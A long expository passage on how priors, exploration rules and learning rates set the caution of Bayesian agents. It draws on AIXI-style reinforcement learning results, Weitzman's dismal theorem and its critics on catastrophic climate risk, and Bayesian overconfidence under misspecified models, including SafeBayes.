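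If a failed attempt loses only one step's reward, an agent with this prior makes one attempt and then stops. A designer can make it persist by spreading the prior over environments in which only the nth attempt succeeds, for different values of n. Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 0.5 per step, a failed attempt yields 0, a successful one yields 1 per step from then on, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Another attempt is worthwhile if its probability of success is above 1/11.

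Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.001 to the possibility that no attempt ever succeeds, and otherwise gives each attempt an even chance of success. The agent then makes 13 attempts before it gives up. If the designer lowers the 0.001 to one in a million, the agent makes 23. Suppose each attempt also has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, a danger that the prior treats as negligible. The agent then has about a 25% chance of surviving 13 attempts and about a 9% chance of surviving 23.

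The agent does not learn of this danger from experience, because it never observes its own destruction. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying on the path it follows falls to zero over time, whatever the true probability is. AIXI may still assign a high probability of death to paths it never takes, as the dogmatic farm program does.

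The range of the rewards also matters. Adding a constant to every reward does not normally change the behavior of an agent with linear utility, but AIXI's mathematics implicitly treats death as a reward of 0 forever. Martin and colleagues show that an agent of this type that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if the designer shifts them to run from −1 to 0.

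### When data overwhelm the prior

Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. This is true of every universal prior in pure prediction, where the predictor sees the next outcome whatever it guessed. When a predictor uses such a prior on a computable sequence of digits, its number of errors has an upper limit that depends on the complexity of the sequence, and changing the language used to measure complexity changes that limit only by a constant.

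An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it does not take may never improve.

Evidence does remove the prior's influence if no mistake is permanent and the agent becomes increasingly far-sighted. Hutter proved this for a class of environments in which an agent can always get from any state to any other. A fixed period of exploration then takes up a shrinking share of the future that the agent cares about, so it eventually learns to act optimally. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the agent's horizon has to keep growing, since otherwise a dogmatic prior can keep it acting suboptimally even in these environments. The theorem also requires the designer to exclude permanent traps from the model class, which makes the agent reckless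 about any traps the world does contain.

A prior can also have a lasting effect without being designed to. Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent, whatever its prior over the computable environments, learns to act optimally in all of them. At some point it judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any later improvement elsewhere.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, which has a prior probability of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward.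 Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it never tries again, even if the action would have given 1 from step 150.

### Whether a simple prior is less arbitrary

Leike and Hutter agree that the priors in their proofs are unnatural. A natural simplicity prior would give the traps little weight, because a program that punishes deviations from π must contain a description of π. If that description takes 30 bits, the environment with the trap gets roughly a billionth of the weight of the same environment without it. For every program that punishes deviation, there is also one of about the same length that rewards it, so simplicity alone gives an agent little reason to follow any particular policy.

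This is a good reply when π is complicated, but doing nothing takes very few bits to describe. A program's length also depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine (the idealized computer that runs it), which someone has to choose. The dogmatic machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 4 bits for the farm and 10 bits for ε = 1/1,000. A designer could rule out machines that take a long program to simulate on some reference machine, but would then have to choose the reference machine. Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines by comparing how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

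Hutter co-wrote both the 2015 paper and *From AGI to ASI*, which says that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, since translating from one machine to another adds only a constant to program lengths. That argument is sound for prediction, where a constant means a fixed number of extra errors, but an agent may not survive its first error. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate version of the agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources, in which case the designer would choose the data instead of the machine.

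### Adding exploration

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by maximizing expected utility. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The dogmatic farm program would draw the world without the trap 10% of the time, so it would sow the new seed after ten draws on average. If the soil survived, the program would permanently rule out the trap.

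*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected value of Thompson sampling converges to the best the agent can achieve from its current position, for any environment in the model class. Leike explains that this works because an agent that draws an overly optimistic environment acts on it and discovers the error when it gets less reward than expected. Acting on an overly pessimistic environment may teach the agent nothing, but it discovers that error when it draws a better environment.

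Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward even when nothing is dangerous. In an example adapted from Leike, one of 101 slot machines always pays 0.99. Of the other 100, one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. Compared with playing the best machine throughout, a Bayesian agent loses 1 in total over 100 plays because it plays the first machine, while an agent using Thompson sampling loses about 50 because it searches for the best one.

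If the new seed does ruin the soil, a program using Thompson sampling is certain to sow it eventually and earn 0 from then on, because the old seed's harvests never change the 10% probability. The program still satisfies the theorem, since every action is equally good once the soil is ruined.

Cohen and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond Thompson sampling to every *asymptotically optimal* agent, meaning one that eventually does as well as is still possible in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever, any such agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. In the real world, losing that ability would usually mean that the agent can do very little. The agent must keep trying every action because, for any action it stopped trying, there is a computable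 environment in which one more try would lead to maximum reward forever. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

Given this, they think it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he knew he might be missing a lot.

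Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. If a mentor sows the new seed and the soil survives, the dogmatic belief disappears. A mentor who always sows the old seed leaves it intact. The designer must therefore find a mentor who is bold enough to be informative but careful enough to be safe. (A related agent in Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also has a mentor, but an explicit number sets its caution.)

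In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call finding safe ways to explore that still overcome dogmatic beliefs a critical open challenge. They study agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's responses, and find that this can make the problem worse, because such an agent may treat the mere fact that it has deviated as evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards.

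### How much caution the prior sets

On the farm, the designer's prior probability of a trap, w, works as a caution setting. If the trap is permanent, the program switches seed only if (1 − w) × 0.9 is more than 0.3, or w is below 2/3. A designer who wanted the program to keep to an approved policy could choose any w above 2/3.

The designer has less control when the program can recover. Suppose the trap lasts k years, after which the program can go back to earning 0.3 with the old seed. With a discount factor of γ per year, it switches if

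w < 0.6 / (0.9 − 0.3γᵏ).

| How long the trap lasts | Highest w at which the program switches, γ = 0.9 | Highest w at which the program switches, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Forever | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the trap lasts a year and the program is patient, it tries the new seed unless it is more than 99.5% sure there is a trap, and the first harvest shows whether there is one. The value of information works as the Bayesian claim predicts, and the designer's prior hardly matters. If the trap is permanent, patience makes no difference. The program switches to the new seed if its prior probability of a trap is 0.6 and keeps the old seed for life if it is 0.7, and it cannot safely observe anything that would show which prior was better.

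Like an investor's risk aversion, w can be right or wrong, and other people may have relevant evidence. If a neighbour has already sown the new seed on similar soil, a program that can see the result no longer depends on its designer's guess. No neighbour can provide such evidence about a risk that would affect everyone at once, which is why economists still disagree about what probability to give catastrophic warming.

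## Climate policy with an unbounded worst case

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that a society that updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility can put an infinite value on protecting its future consumption, however much data it has. He called this the "dismal theorem", and his main example was catastrophic warming.

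### When the spread is known

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting climate damage. The utility function has constant relative risk aversion, so people's willingness to gamble a given percentage of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), where η measures the curvature of the utility function. With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

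Suppose society can move a little consumption into the future with certainty. Leaving aside discounting, each unit that arrives is worth

P = E[C^(−η)] = E[exp(−ηY)]

units today, where Y is the logarithm of C. The higher P is, the more society should be willing to give up now.

If Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average has a simple formula:

P = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

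With η = 2 and μ = 0, P is about 1.65 when s = 0.5 and about 7.4 when s = 1. Uncertainty makes society more careful by a finite amount.

### When society has to learn the spread

Now suppose that society knows μ but has to estimate s from n observations. Weitzman suggests thinking of each observation, very loosely, as the result of a scientific study. He uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), since a prior of this form does not depend on the units of measurement. If the observations have variance v around μ, Bayes' rule gives

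p(s | data) ∝ s^(−(n+k)) · exp(−nv/(2s²)).

To predict Y, society averages the normal density over this posterior. The result is a Student-t distribution:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2).

With many observations it looks almost exactly like a normal distribution near the centre, but its tails are *fat*. Far from μ, the density falls only as a power of the distance, |y − μ|^(−(n+k)), while a normal density falls faster than any exponential. This matters because

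P = ∫ exp(−ηy) f(y) dy.

As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity. The value of an extra unit of consumption, exp(−ηy), grows exponentially, while the probability density of y shrinks only as a power of |y|. Their product grows without limit, so P is infinite for any finite n and any η above zero. Discounting multiplies P by a positive number, which leaves it infinite. Weitzman concluded that economists' long dispute over the right discount rate for climate policy might matter less than the shape of the tail.

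Averaging the known-spread formula over the posterior for s gives the same result. In the example, s = 3 gives P = exp(18), or about 66 million. If a spread of 3 has a posterior probability of one in a million, that possibility alone adds about 66 to a value that would otherwise be about 1.65. Larger spreads are less likely, but exp(½η²s²) grows much faster than s^(−(n+k)) shrinks.

Weitzman's theorem applies to almost any distribution with an unknown spread, not just the normal distribution. This includes distributions that would rule out unlimited catastrophes if their spread were known.

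### Why more data do not remove the problem

Moderate observations are only weak evidence against a large spread. Once the spread s is large, doubling it makes five moderate observations about 32 times less likely, and twenty about a million times less likely, but the loss from a disaster grows faster than the likelihood falls. The data mostly determine the middle of the distribution. The tail depends on events that nobody has observed, so the prior has a large influence there, as it did on the farm program's belief about a permanent trap.

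More data do move the problem to lower levels of consumption. With the numbers above and k = 1, as outcomes get worse, their contribution to P shrinks until consumption falls to exp(−n/2) of today's level, then grows. That level is 8% of today's consumption with five observations and less than 0.005% with twenty. The table shows P when society treats any consumption below a certain minimum as equal to that minimum.

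| Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Spread known | Spread learned from 20 observations | Spread learned from 5 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 32.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 617 |

With twenty observations, the size of the minimum makes no visible difference, although P would still be infinite without one. Weitzman accepts that for any fixed minimum, P converges to its known-spread value as data accumulate. His argument about climate therefore depends on the evidence being thin. He contrasts warming with asteroids. We can learn a lot about the chance of a large impact from asteroids' orbits and past collisions, but no comparable record exists for such a fast release of greenhouse gases.

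The prior can thin the tail just as data can, because k and n appear together in the exponent. Choosing a large k gives large spreads very little probability before any observations.

### The bound that sets the amount of caution

To get a finite answer, Weitzman imposes a minimum consumption, D, which he compares to a starvation level. He derives it from a parameter modelled on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death. Call it V. Someone with V = 100 would need about 1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If the utility of death is zero and utility rises continuously from zero at D, then

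D = [1 + (η − 1)V]^(−1/(η−1)),

which is simply 1/(1 + V) when η is 2.

Weitzman considers V = 100 a rough match for estimates of the value of individual lives, which gives a D of about 1%. But V in his model has to represent the value of something like civilization, or life on Earth, which is presumably much higher. With V = 1,000, D is about 0.1%. In the table, raising V from 100 to 1,000 increases P from 5.2 to 32.5 when there are five observations. He says that a cost-benefit analysis closed in this way "depends critically" on V.

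The parameter matters even when the probability of catastrophe is known. Weitzman calculates that, with η = 2 and V = 1,000, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The figure falls to 33% with V = 100 and to 5% with V = 10. He hopes for accuracy in V only to within about a factor of ten, so the recommended climate policy could range from an expensive one to one that would take most of the world's income.

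In principle V describes people's preferences, just as risk aversion describes an investor's. Economists can estimate the value of an individual life from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. They have no similar evidence about the value of civilization, so the modeler has to choose a number, and that number determines the amount of caution.

### How likely is extreme warming?

Weitzman's illustration starts with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks, this would be about 1.2°C. With feedbacks of combined strength f, it becomes 1.2/(1 − f)°C, so when f is close to 1, a small change in f greatly changes the warming.

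In 2009 Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 studies and put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C (a feedback factor f of 0.828) at about 5%, and above 10°C (f = 0.88) at about 1%. He then added 0.067 to f for greenhouse gases released by the warming itself, for example from permafrost, which raised the two temperatures to 11.5°C and 22.6°C. He rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called the results "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), his earlier version, used a 2% chance of a sensitivity above 8°C.

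William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the standard models of climate policy, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) to the averaging of upper limits from independent studies, because it gives a study with ten observations as much influence as one with 10,000. Combining the evidence properly would give a narrower range. He also says that Weitzman offered no empirical basis for roughly doubling the temperatures to account for further feedbacks.

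Newer assessments report much less extreme figures. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, calculated a Bayesian 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. Records of past climates provided their strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C. The sixth assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely (90%) range of 2 to 5°C. If the remaining 10% is split evenly, the chance of exceeding 5°C is about 5%. Weitzman gave that same chance to exceeding 7°C, before his adjustment for released gases.

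Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, added temperatures up to 2024. They estimated 1.81°C (very likely range 1.28 to 2.33°C) for a shorter-term measure, the warming when carbon dioxide doubles after rising 1% a year. That is only slightly higher than estimates from data ending in 2019.

These results weaken Weitzman's illustration considerably. They affect his theorem less, because it concerns the shape of the tail beyond such ranges. The IPCC also has only medium confidence in its upper limit of 5°C. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2024) shows how much such limits depend on the analyst. One reasonable reading of the evidence from the last ice age alone gives a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.7°C, and another gives 2.6 to 4.7°C. The choice of climate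 model and prior can also change the result.

### What an infinite value implies for policy

An infinite P doesn't mean society should spend everything. P is the value of the first unit moved to the future, and later units are worth less because people in the future then have something to live on. Suppose η is 2 and future consumption will be 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. P is infinite, but the best amount to set aside is about 13% of today's consumption. If the probability of zero consumption is one in a million, P is still infinite and the best amount is about 0.6%.

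Several economists have dismissed the theorem on these grounds. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, thinks they are too quick, because their argument assumes that society can deliver consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only makes catastrophes less likely. In his version, the probability density of a temperature rise T falls like T^(−q), and consumption falls like T^(−r). Utility then falls like T^(r(η−1)), and its expected value is finite only if

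q > 1 + r(η − 1).

Nordhaus's climate model uses r = 2, and a simple model in which f is normally distributed gives q = 2. With these values, expected utility is finite only if η is below 1.5. If η = 2, every policy that leaves the tail this fat has an expected utility of minus infinity.

The formula then gives no basis for choosing a policy, since it cannot rank two policies that both score minus infinity. Millner notes that one can instead ignore temperatures above some limit, find the best policy, and keep raising the limit. If the best policy converges as the limit rises, it converges to spending everything. Nordhaus raises the opposite possibility, that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they don't affect the choice between policies, however bad they are.

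### Changing the prior

Nordhaus argues that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must shrink more slowly than that value rises. Getting a finite answer therefore requires changing either the probabilities or the curvature of the utility function.

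Nordhaus's objection to the probabilities is that scientists don't learn about the climate by starting from ignorance and drawing a sample. Much of what they know comes from physics. He also proposes an upper limit on climate sensitivity, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data. A simple fit of temperature to carbon dioxide in those data gives about 11°C. That overstates the sensitivity, because past warming released carbon dioxide as well as resulting from it, so he suggests giving no probability to anything above roughly 12°C.

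Even if warming has an upper limit, the damage it causes may not. Economists usually assume that warming of T multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + cT²), where c is a constant. Weitzman prefers exp(−cT²). If both formulas are set to give a 2% loss at 2.5°C, they also nearly agree at 5°C, where the loss is just under 8%. But at 20°C the first leaves 43% of consumption and the second 27%, and no data can show which is right. Millner adds that the usual formulas leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some possible temperature, the infinite result returns even without a fat tail.

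Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below c shrinks in proportion to c^a. P is then infinite only if η is at least a. Nordhaus estimated a at 4.2 for all declines of at least about 15%, and at 2.4, give or take 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. He takes 3 as a typical value and concludes that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. His threshold is one too high, because he uses a formula for the density with an exponent estimated from the cumulative distribution. With η = 2, both estimates still imply a finite P, but the margin is narrow for the worst disasters, which matter most here. His data also describe single countries that could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it.

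The disagreement is partly about which quantity has the fat tail. Nordhaus applies it to consumption, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme losses far more likely. In Nordhaus's version with a = 3, a fall to a millionth of today's consumption is a billion times less likely than a fall to a thousandth. In Weitzman's version, using the Student-t distribution from five observations, it is only about thirty times less likely.

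Millner traces Weitzman's tail to the fat-tailed prior s^(−k), and sees no good argument that this prior is the right way to express ignorance about consumption growth. Maximum entropy, another standard method for choosing a prior, gives an exponential prior and removes the power-law tail. But P is still infinite in the normal model, because exp(½η²s²) grows faster than exp(−s) shrinks. A half-normal prior makes P finite if its scale is below 1/η, which is 0.5 in the example, but not if its scale is 1.

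The designer could also rule out spreads above some maximum. The known-spread formula gives about 3,000 for a maximum of 2 and 66 million for a maximum of 3. Weitzman objects that all such priors replace infinity with a number that depends on a cut-off nobody knows how to choose.

### Changing the curvature

Nordhaus thinks the utility function leads to absurd choices because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. It implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even if the probability is 1 divided by a number with a million digits. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

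Millner considers this the objection that succeeds. He proposes a utility function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth an amount proportional to

(b + C/η)^(−η),

where b is a positive constant. With b = 0 this is Weitzman's function. With any larger b, the value of an extra unit stays finite even at zero consumption, so P is finite for any distribution of future consumption, including one that gives some probability to zero.

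The constant b also limits caution. Without discounting, P cannot exceed (1 + 1/(ηb))^η. With η = 4, the value in Millner's example, this limit is about 4 billion for b = 0.001, 150 for b = 0.1, and 2.4 for b = 1. Millner calculates that when consumption has a very fat-tailed distribution, P itself changes by a factor of about 100 million between b = 0.001 and b = 1, and changes little once b is above 1.

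Millner takes this as evidence that b above 1 might be a good choice, since the tail then hardly affects the result. But b = 1 implies that an extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to people with nothing as it is to people today, which few people would accept about a famine. Millner says someone has to justify the choice of b, which he regards as an ethical and empirical question about how bad a catastrophe would be.

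He also argues that if utility has a lower limit, even a very low one, events of sufficiently small probability do not affect the choice between policies. How small the probability must be depends on the limit. For example, Weitzman's function with V = 1,000 has a lower limit, but a 0.5% chance of catastrophe still justifies giving up 83% of consumption.

Surveying people about their own attitude to risk might not settle the matter either. Millner shows that when people differ in how risk-averse they are, and risk aversion has no upper limit, a society's total utility can fall to minus infinity at a positive level of consumption even if no individual's utility does. The total then depends on the most risk-averse people, however few they are, and a survey would probably miss them.

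## Statistical models that are all wrong

Weitzman's society could become infinitely cautious because its posterior never ruled out a very large spread. But an agent that follows Bayes' rule can also become too confident. If every hypothesis in its model class is false, it can become almost certain of one of them even though the evidence favours none.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. But the coin is fair, so the two hypotheses are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses this example to show how misspecification leads to overconfidence.

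A head is four times as likely under the 0.8 hypothesis as under the 0.2 hypothesis, and a tail is a quarter as likely. Each toss therefore multiplies or divides the odds by 4, which moves their logarithm up or down by ln 4, or about 1.39. The odds in favour of 0.8 are

4^(heads − tails).

With a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √n after n tosses, or 10 after 100 tosses. A result of 55 heads and 45 tails is therefore ordinary, yet it gives odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, in favour of 0.8. A result of 45 heads would have given the same odds in favour of 0.2. The odds are at least this extreme in 37% of runs of 100 tosses, and one of the hypotheses has a posterior probability above 99% in 76% of them. More data make the agent more confident, since a typical difference after 10,000 tosses is 100, which gives odds of 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits.

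If the agent's utility is linear in money and it has seen 55 heads, it will risk $1 million to win $1 on a bet that heads will outnumber tails in the next 1,000 tosses. Its true chance of winning is about 49%, so it loses about $513,000 on average. If those 1,000 tosses include only 480 heads, the agent becomes even more certain than before, but now that the probability of heads is 0.2, and it will risk $1 million on tails.

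A concave utility function gives an agent only limited protection when all its models are wrong. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility assigns heads a probability of 0.8 and can bet on each coin toss at even odds. It will stake 60% of its wealth on heads each time, and after five heads and five tails it will have about 11% of its original wealth left.

The value of information does not make the agent cautious either. If the agent can take either side of an even $1 bet on the next 1,000 tosses, it will pay at most $0.000002 to find out which of its hypotheses is true. It uses the posterior to calculate both its aversion to risk and its willingness to learn, and the posterior leaves it almost no uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

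The agent does better when one hypothesis is closer to the truth, but it may need a lot of data. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the posterior eventually settles on 0.8. After 50 tosses, though, it still fails to favour 0.8 about 10% of the time, which would almost never happen if the true probability were 0.8.

### Evolutionary trees

Biologists use Bayes' rule to work out from DNA how species are related. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) is motivated by the puzzle that these calculations often give a particular evolutionary tree a probability close to 100%. The earliest such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites (positions in the sequence). Biologists have since found that, depending on the model of evolution they assume, the same data can support conflicting trees with similar confidence, so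 at least one of those trees must be wrong.

Yang and Zhu worked out what happens to the posterior as data accumulate, when two models are equally far from the truth. They measure distance by how much worse a model predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution does, using the logarithm of the probability. They also allow each model to have adjustable numbers, which the data determine. The outcome depends on the two models' predictions at their best-fitting values:

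- If the models are identical or overlap at those values, the posterior settles at a reasonable figure, such as 1/2.
- If the models are distinct but make the same predictions in the limit, the posterior keeps varying from one dataset to another, even with unlimited data.
- If the models are wrong and still make different predictions, the posterior goes to 0 in some datasets and to 1 in others.

A fair coin produces the polarized result, in which the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one of two wrong hypotheses. If the hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, which are closer to the truth than 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior probability of 0.4 lies between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% of datasets with a million.

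An agent can also become overconfident when the two hypotheses are not equally wrong. If they are 0.42 and 0.6, the agent will favor 0.42, the better one, in the long run. But after 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of datasets still lead it to give 0.6 a probability above 99%. This happens because the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. An agent that compares 0.40 with 0.42, which err in the same direction, will reliably come to prefer 0.42.

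Choosing between evolutionary trees can resemble the case of 0.42 and 0.6. Four species can form three trees, depending on which pairs are most closely related. To judge between the trees, a biologist needs a model of how DNA changes, and that model is never exactly right. Yang and Zhu simulated 1,000 DNA datasets of each size, in which sites changed at different rates, and analysed them with a model that assumes one rate for all sites. The branch separating the two pairs was very short, so the true tree was hard to distinguish from the others.

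| DNA sites | Datasets giving the true tree less than 1% | Datasets giving a wrong tree more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

A biologist who increased the data from 1,000 sites to 10,000 would be about four times as likely to become nearly certain of a wrong tree. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true tree, but well before that point it can put nearly all its probability on a wrong one.

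With real data, nobody knows the right answer, but one can test whether a confident conclusion survives small changes in the sample. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, did this for a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model of the kind that central banks use. The original analysis had given one version a probability of 0.99. They drew 1,000 new samples from the original data and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of the samples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across the samples. A study of brain scans had a similar problem. It had given a probability of 1.00 to the conclusion that sound enters a speech network through one particular region, but some of the new samples gave conclusive support to another region.

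Oelrich and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, the evidence for one model over another varies most between samples when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, are flexible in ways they do not share, and underestimate how variable the data are. An agent that considers only a few sharply different hypotheses is therefore especially likely to become overconfident.

### Accurate data that make predictions worse

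None of the biologists' models correctly described how DNA changes. Grünwald and van Ommen found that a posterior can also fail when one of the models gives the right answer to the question of interest.

In their main experiments, each data point has 50 predictors, x₁ to x₅₀, and an outcome y. The true relation is

y = 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise,

so the other 46 predictors are irrelevant. The agent doesn't know this. It considers 51 models, which use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 predictors, and it has standard priors over the models, the coefficients and the size of the noise. All 51 models assume that the noise has the same variance at every point.

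This last assumption is false. About half of the points are ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20. At the rest, the outcome and every predictor are 0. These "easy" points lie exactly on the line that the agent is trying to learn, so one would expect them to be harmless.

With constant noise variance and no easy points, standard Bayesian inference identified the right predictors and estimated its own error correctly. With the easy points, it favoured models with many irrelevant predictors. Up to a sample size of 100, its squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class, and it underestimated that error. It recovered only with much more data, and needed more still with 100 candidate predictors instead of 50. In a related curve-fitting experiment with 100 data points, the agent predicted very well from the 50 or so ordinary points alone. Adding 50 perfectly accurate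 points made its predictions worse.

This happens because Bayes' rule scores the posterior by the probability that its hypotheses, averaged together, give to the data. At an easy point every predictor is 0, so lines with very different coefficients make nearly the same prediction, while at ordinary points their predictions differ. The average of their predictive distributions is therefore narrow at easy points and wide elsewhere, like the real noise. No single model in the class can do this, so a mixture of many bad lines fits the data better than the good line alone.

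Grünwald and van Ommen point out that this is consistent with a theorem by Andrew Barron, which applies even when all the models are wrong. It guarantees that Bayesian predictions will do almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class when they are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An agent whose utility is that score therefore loses little from misspecification. The guarantee does not cover squared error or other utilities an agent might have.

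They describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data behave this way. The experiments show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens.

### Slowing down the update

Their remedy is to make the agent learn more slowly. In place of Bayes' rule, it uses

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η,

where η is the learning rate. With η = 1 this is the standard posterior, and with η = 0 the agent never learns anything.

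With η = 0.1, the coin agent that has seen 55 heads and 45 tails has odds of 4 to 1 instead of a million to one, so it will risk at most $4 to win $1 on the next 1,000 tosses. But a fixed rate only delays the problem. After 10,000 tosses, a typical difference of 100 between heads and tails again gives odds of a million to one. The rate would have to keep falling as the data accumulated.

A formula in Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, makes it easier to see what η does. The standard posterior is the distribution q that minimizes

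(average of −ln likelihood under q) + KL(q, prior),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Introducing a learning rate multiplies the KL term by 1/η. The learning rate therefore plays the same part as λ in an impact penalty, except that it penalizes changes in the agent's beliefs instead of changes in the world.

η would be a caution setting if a designer chose it by hand, but Grünwald and van Ommen choose it from the data with a method they call SafeBayes. They start with a list of candidate rates, which runs from 1 down to 1/256 in their main experiments. For each rate, the agent goes through the data in order. Before each new point, it uses that rate to compute the posterior from the earlier points. It then calculates the average loss for a single hypothesis drawn at random from this posterior, where the loss is −ln of the probability the hypothesis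 gives the new point. SafeBayes adds up these losses and picks the rate with the lowest total.

SafeBayes scores hypotheses one at a time rather than scoring their averaged prediction. Suppose the posterior in the coin example is evenly split. The averaged prediction gives heads a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the outcome. A hypothesis drawn at random has a loss of 0.22 if it favoured the outcome and 1.61 if it did not, for an average of 0.92. Under SafeBayes, a posterior therefore does not score better because its bad hypotheses happen to cancel out. A more conventional Bayesian method, which chooses η by how well the averaged prediction does, picked rates close to 1 in the regression experiments and did not solve the problem.

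SafeBayes predicted far better than the standard posterior when the noise assumption was false, and only slightly worse when it was true. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy with the easy points as without them, as one would expect when half of the points carry little information. Of the four versions that Grünwald and van Ommen tried, one was not competitive and none of the other three was clearly best.

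SafeBayes helps an agent find the best hypothesis in its class, but that hypothesis may still be bad. In the coin example, a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior has an expected loss of 0.92 on the next toss, whether the posterior favours 0.8, favours 0.2 or is evenly split. The method therefore does not systematically slow the agent's learning, and the agent may still bet $1 million.

### Can the data set the learning rate?

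Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address how to choose η. In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) explain that one can set some data aside and infer η from how well the posterior performs on them. They use separate data because giving η a prior and updating on the same data, as one would for any other unknown, is not justified. This method gives a posterior for η itself, so the agent can take its uncertainty about η into account.

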